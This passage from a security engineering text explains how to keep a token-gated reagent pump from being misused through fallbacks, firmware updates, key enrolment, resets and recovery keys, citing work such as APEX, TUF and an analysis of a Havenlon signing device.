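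The fallback must work without a token, so an attacker can trigger it by blocking messages. Designers should therefore choose an action that is acceptable whenever an attacker triggers it, and give it narrow limits. A car that loses its token may drive to the nearest safe stopping place, but not to its original destination. In the roadside study, a refusal leaves the junction's normal signals in place, which is safe for other traffic. But the ambulance loses its priority, and an attacker might be able to cause that delay by flooding the network.

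AI chips usually have more time. Software can save its work when the allowance runs low, and Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. A chip that controls a vehicle or a hospital device would still need a fallback on separate hardware.

### Proving that the permitted action ran

A gate that can block unauthorized doses does not prove to the issuer that an authorized dose was delivered. A compromised pump could accept the token, leave the motor off and report that it had delivered 40 mL. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes hardware designed to detect such false reports. The system, first called VAPE and later renamed APEX, is meant for very small microcontrollers and works even if an attacker controls all the ordinary software.

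For the pump, a proof would work as follows:

1. The issuer sends a fresh random challenge and specifies which section of code should run and where it should store its result.
2. When the processor reaches the first instruction of that code, a hardware monitor sets a one-bit flag to 1. No software can write to this flag.
3. The monitor changes the flag to 0 if anything interrupts the code or if it exits early. It does the same if anything alters the code, the result or the challenge before the proof is complete.
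4. A fixed program in read-only memory computes an HMAC over the challenge, the code, the result and the flag. Only this program can read the key.
5. The issuer computes the HMAC it would expect with the flag at 1, and compares the two.

Malware can still prevent the code from running, but it cannot forge a valid proof that the code ran. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues formally verified the monitor's rules. They demonstrated the system on a fire sensor whose code read the temperature and humidity and sounded a buzzer for two seconds.

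The monitor reportedly adds 12% to the logic and 2% to the registers of a chip that already has the earlier attestation hardware. Together, the monitor and that hardware add about 16% to the logic and 6% to the registers of the plain microcontroller. Computing a proof over 8 kB of memory takes about 0.9 seconds at 8 MHz, a short delay after a 20-second dose.

The ban on interruptions is harder to accommodate because the pump's processor could not respond to network messages during the dose without losing the proof. A laboratory might therefore give the motor its own microcontroller. An emergency stop should cut the motor's power directly, without waiting for the dispensing code to finish.

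A proof of execution shows that software ran, but not that it had the intended physical effect. The fire sensor can prove that its code switched on the buzzer's output, but the buzzer would stay silent if its wire were cut. The pump's code should therefore read a flow sensor and include the measured volume in its result. The issuer would then have evidence that the sensor reported 40 mL, although someone with physical access could still tamper with the sensor.

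A power cut resets the flag to 0 even after a full dose, so the pump may have delivered liquid even if the proof is missing. Someone must therefore measure the liquid before the issuer approves more.

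## Updates, recovery and key replacement as ways around the token

The gate in front of the pump's motor works only while the controller runs the right program and trusts the right key. Somebody has to be able to change both, because programs have bugs and people lose keys. Anyone who can change either one can get 400 mL out of the pump without forging a token, by installing firmware that skips the check or by replacing the issuer's public key with their own.

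In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual model for companies that let software agents act, Goujon (2026) promises that every admitted action carries a verified authorization. This depends on intact keys and a correct check on every route to the action, and maintenance can break either. IETF's *RFC 9124*, which covers firmware updates for small connected devices, describes an update as "by definition, remote code execution". A device that accepts a company's firmware has to trust that company to behave correctly.

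### Six maintenance powers over the pump

| Power | How someone could use it to release reagent | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Install a program that skips the token check | Require signatures from the manufacturer and the laboratory, and refuse old versions |
| Key enrolment | Enrol their own key as the issuer's | Require a signature from a root key that stays offline |
| Factory reset | Clear the counters, or make the pump trust the next issuer that connects | Erase the keys too, and refuse doses until the root key's holders enrol the pump again |
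| Debug port | Rewrite the controller's memory directly | Lock the port permanently before the pump leaves the factory |
| Emergency override | Run the motor without a token | Require a physical switch, limit the volume and record each use |
| Repair | Fit a controller that has no check, or wire the motor around it | Have a second person confirm that the repaired pump refuses a bad token |

Requiring the laboratory's signature on updates protects the laboratory from changes that the manufacturer considers harmless. The IETF gives the example of an update that removes a feature the manufacturer perhaps doesn't know a customer's safety system depends on. It describes separate rights to write firmware and to approve it for use, and a device can require proof of both.

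If a factory reset sets the counter to zero but keeps the key, the counter no longer stops old tokens. The seven computers in *Hello Again* that detected a rollback discarded the TPM's saved state and started with an empty TPM so that they could boot. Keys created before the reset no longer loaded, so the lost counters no longer protected anything usable. The pump should likewise erase its keys and counters together, but keep its record of the oldest firmware it may run.

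Emergency controls should let anyone stop the pump's motor without a token. Starting it without one is hard to justify for a reagent pump, because a late dose rarely endangers anybody. A coolant pump might need an override, but the override could be limited to opening the coolant line at a fixed rate while someone holds a switch beside the pump.

Repairs require similar limits, since a technician may need to run the motor before the pump can accept tokens again. Medam and Bruce describe hardware states for development, production, service and decommissioning, each of which restricts the keys a chip can use. In its service state, the pump could run test programs with water but have no access to its approval keys. If the technician replaces the controller, the new one should get a new device number so that tokens for the old controller don't work on it.

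### Finding the smallest group that can release reagent

Wu and colleagues propose a method for finding the smallest groups of independently controlled parties that can make an action happen. It counts maintenance powers as well as ordinary approvals. Applied to the pump, it works as follows:

1. Specify one action, such as a 40 mL dose from pump 17.
2. Count components as one party if the same administrator, update channel or recovery process controls them.
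3. List every route to the action, including updates, resets, overrides and repairs.
4. Write down which parties must cooperate on each route.
5. Cross out any group that contains a smaller group on the list.

Suppose every dose needs signatures from the issuer, which the laboratory's administrator controls, and from a safety server, which the safety officer controls. The manufacturer can sign firmware by itself, and a technician can enrol keys from a service laptop. The controller isn't a party because it only follows its program.

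| Route | Parties it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | Administrator and safety officer | Keep |
| Update that removes the check | Manufacturer | Keep |
| Enrolment of the technician's own keys | Technician | Keep |
| Enrolment of keys that the administrator supplies | Administrator and technician | Cross out, because the technician can act alone |

The manufacturer or the technician can release reagent without either of the two signatures required for each dose. The laboratory could fix this by also requiring the safety officer's signature on updates and new keys. Releasing reagent would then take two parties, one of them the safety officer.

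Two problems remain. The safety officer probably can't read firmware, so the manufacturer might hide a harmful change in an update that the officer approves. The method counts the parties who must agree but doesn't measure how easily someone could deceive them. Also, if one IT department can reset both the administrator's and the safety officer's passwords, the two officials count as one party. Wu and colleagues give a similar example in which a payment needs two of three approvers, but all three recover their accounts through the same service.

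The method also tests whether a party can change the check's rules, supply everything the check requires, turn it off or bypass it. Each weakness needs its own remedy. For example, removing a diagnostic program that drives the motor directly does not prevent an update that makes the check always return "match".

### Certificate replacement in Havenlon's signing device

Wu and colleagues applied the method to a device from Havenlon, their employer. The device signs messages with a key in a secure element. In their model, the ordinary route to a signature needs five trust domains: a Linux computer that prepares the request, a user who signs it, an online service that also signs it, a chip called the Arbiter that checks both signatures, and a security chip that makes the final signature.

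The Arbiter checks the two approvals against stored certificates, which contain the public keys of the user and the service. The researchers found that the Linux computer could send the Arbiter a message that overwrote these certificates, and they found no separate approval for the change. The computer could therefore install certificates for two keys of its own and sign both approvals itself. The approvals would then no longer depend on the user or the service, which leaves a set of three domains: the Linux computer, the Arbiter and the security chip.

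After the replacement, the Linux computer can supply every input the Arbiter checks, and Wu and colleagues describe the Arbiter as evaluating its inputs mechanically. If both chips simply follow their programs, an attacker who controls the computer may not have to compromise either of them to obtain a signature, even though Wu and colleagues conclude that the computer still cannot complete the signature alone. They also warn that treating a predictable service as an independent decision-maker overstates how many parties an action needs.

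The analysis has not been peer-reviewed. Havenlon funded it and employs all three researchers, the source code is not public, and nobody has independently reproduced the results. The researchers assumed, but did not establish, that separate parties control the two chips. They leave open whether someone could bypass the Arbiter in a deployed device, for example through the internal connection to the security chip or an update. The certificate problem is still credible, partly because it reflects badly on the company's own design.

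### Secure boot and signed updates

Secure boot prevents a controller from starting firmware that the manufacturer did not sign. *Keyless Entry* (2025), a study of attacks on protected flash memory, describes the usual sequence on Android phones, which would also suit the pump:

1. The processor starts with a small program in read-only memory.
2. That program uses a public key stored in fuses to check the signature on the next program.
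3. Each program checks the one after it before handing over control.

An attacker can still install old firmware because its signature remains valid. If version 6 had a bug in the token check and version 7 fixed it, the attacker could reinstall version 6. The pump should store the lowest version it may run in rollback-resistant memory and refuse anything older.

Without this record, an attacker can always return to a flawed version, as Shen and Qin show for AMD's Milan processors. The read-only program in these processors does not check the version of the program it loads next, and AMD cannot change that read-only program. AMD tied secrets to version numbers, but this would not be enough for the pump, because old firmware needs no secret to switch on the motor.

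The version record must also be stored where an attacker can't roll it back. *Keyless Entry* cites researchers who lowered a version counter in replay-protected flash and restored a wiped Android device to its earlier state. According to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), a device without rollback-resistant memory needs an outside counter service, because otherwise its protection lasts only while the version number stays in working memory.

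The order of steps in an update affects what happens if the update is interrupted. *FAARM* (2025), a design for graphics-processor firmware, has the device check the signature, confirm that the version is higher than the last one it accepted, write and lock the firmware, and only then record the new version. If a pump followed this order and lost power just before the last step, it could have version 9 installed but version 7 on record, and an attacker could then install the older version 8. Recording version 9 first could leave the pump unable to run its old firmware if the new firmware failed.

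The pump can avoid both problems by keeping the old firmware in a spare slot. It starts version 9, tests it, and raises the minimum before it accepts any tokens. If the power fails before the pump finishes, it repeats these steps at the next startup.

None of this helps if an attacker can get harmful firmware signed, and an HSM on an internet-connected server can become a signing oracle for updates just as it can for doses. For critical devices, the IETF recommends preparing the instructions for each update on a protected machine, such as a computer with no network connection. A manufacturer that releases firmware a few times a year can work this way, but the pump's issuer can't because it must approve doses within seconds. The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used design for secure software updates, forbids relying on automated online keys for files that devices will install.

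### Replacing a key by numbered epochs

Replacing the issuer's key creates a period when some pumps have the new key and others don't. Numbered epochs make the change orderly. The laboratory adds a two-byte epoch number to *m*, which brings the message to 49 bytes, and each pump stores the lowest epoch it will accept. A planned change from epoch 7 to epoch 8 works as follows:

1. The issuer's hardware creates a new key pair. The root key's holders sign a message that contains the new public key and the number 8.
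2. Each pump checks the root signature and saves the new key. For now it accepts both epochs.
3. The issuer starts signing with the new key and reissues any valid, unused tokens from epoch 7.
4. The root key's holders sign an order to raise the minimum to 8. Each pump saves that number, erases the old key and refuses every token from epoch 7.

The issuer should reissue tokens from its own records, rather than exchange any token that has a valid signature. If somebody has stolen the old key, an exchange would turn forged tokens into genuine ones. Each replacement should keep the original's counter value, so that the pump accepts either the original or the replacement, but not both. If tokens last only two minutes, the laboratory can wait for the old ones to expire instead of reissuing them.

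Before the final step, the laboratory should confirm that the new key works. Microsoft advises customers of its device-update service to send a harmless test update signed with the new key and check that their devices install it. The laboratory could test its own key with a small dose of water. After a theft, however, it should raise the minimum immediately, even though this cancels honest agents' unused tokens and stops any pump that hasn't received the new key.

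With MACs, the epoch can serve as the version number used to derive each pump's key. But if a thief has K_master, the laboratory must replace K_master itself, because the thief can calculate the keys for every later epoch.

### A controller that was offline

Suppose pump 17 spends a year in a cupboard while the laboratory moves from epoch 5 to epoch 8. When somebody switches it on, it rejects every current token because it doesn't have the new key. It also accepts tokens signed with the key from epoch 5, so anyone who stole that key can approve doses at this pump, even though every other pump would reject them.

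The pump has to catch up before it dispenses anything. It can go straight to epoch 8 if the same root key signed every change, but if the root keys have also changed, it must follow the chain of root files. In The Update Framework (TUF), a root file lists the trusted keys for each role and how many of them must sign, according to *Roles and metadata*. *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a discussion of TUF, explains that a device must download every version of this file in order, even those that did not change the keys. The laboratory therefore has to keep all the old files for as long as any pump might need them.

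An attacker who controls the pump's connection could deliver the message for epoch 6 and withhold the later ones. All the signatures would be genuine, and the pump would treat epoch 6 as current. The IETF describes the same attack with firmware that is newer than the installed version but older than the latest. It suggests showing the user an expiry date if the attacker is on the network, and using an online confirmation service if the user may be the attacker.

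For the pump, the laboratory could run a server that signs the current epoch number together with a nonce from the pump. The pump would request this signed message at every startup and refuse doses until it had both a fresh answer and the matching key. The server's key should not be authorized to enrol other keys, so that a thief who stole it could keep an old pump out of date but couldn't make the pump trust a new issuer. The disadvantage is that the pump couldn't start work during a network outage.

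### Lost keys and recovery keys

If a fire destroys the issuer's only signing key, every pump stops once its last tokens expire. A recovery key lets the laboratory enrol a new issuer, but a thief who has the recovery key can also enrol an issuer and use it to approve any dose at every pump that trusts that key.

Using separate keys for different tasks reduces the problem. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, the documentation for a commercial update service, explains that customers who lose the key for signing software can replace it if they still have the root key. Uptane, a related standard for vehicles, divides signing among several roles so that one stolen key does not necessarily compromise the whole system. The root key remains the hardest to replace.

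*The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction* (Xu, 2023) describes how a thief could use a carmaker's stolen root key. If the cars trust version 3 of the root file, the thief can sign a version 4 that lists the thief's own keys. Cars that install version 4 will reject the carmaker's version 5 because it is not signed with the thief's keys. The carmaker would then have to recall every affected car. Xu proposed letting cars erase the later files and start again from version 1.

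Justin Cappos, one of TUF's creators, objected that this would make the cars trust their oldest keys again, and those keys might have leaked since or come from a flawed random number generator. He said that most organisations have about five root keys and require two or three signatures. They typically keep the keys on hardware devices, for example in a safe, and use them every six months or so to check that they still work.

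The number of signatures determines the balance between theft and loss. Suppose each of five keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and a separate 1% chance of being lost:

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that too few keys remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
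| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

These figures hold only if failures are independent, but one burglary could take all five keys if they are kept in the same safe. Whether the holders use separate keys or shares of a single key, as in threshold signing, they should live and work in different places.

The laboratory can also delay a recovery or require someone to visit the pump:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost after an honest loss | Main weakness |
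|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five keys | Takeover with one or two stolen keys | Time to gather three people | Thieves with three keys control every pump |
| 72-hour delay | A takeover that finishes before anyone can react | Three more days without doses | It works only if somebody notices the warning |
| Button on the pump | Remote takeover of the whole fleet | A visit to every pump | Anyone in the room can press it |

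Visiting every device in a large fleet takes a long time. If each of 5,000 pumps takes half an hour, ten technicians working eight hours a day would need about 31 working days, plus travel. That is acceptable for an event that may never happen, but not for routine key changes.

A delay requires a trustworthy clock and a safe way to cancel the recovery. If the current issuer key could cancel it, anyone who stole that key could block its replacement indefinitely. The thief could also keep approving doses during the 72-hour delay, so the pumps should stop dispensing as soon as a recovery begins.

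For this pump, it is probably best to require signatures from three of five offline root keys for routine issuer key changes, and to require a button press at the pump as well when the root keys change. The laboratory could also give its duty officer a separate key that can suspend the current issuer but cannot enrol a new one. A thief who stole that key could idle all 5,000 pumps, which would be costly, but could not release any reagent.
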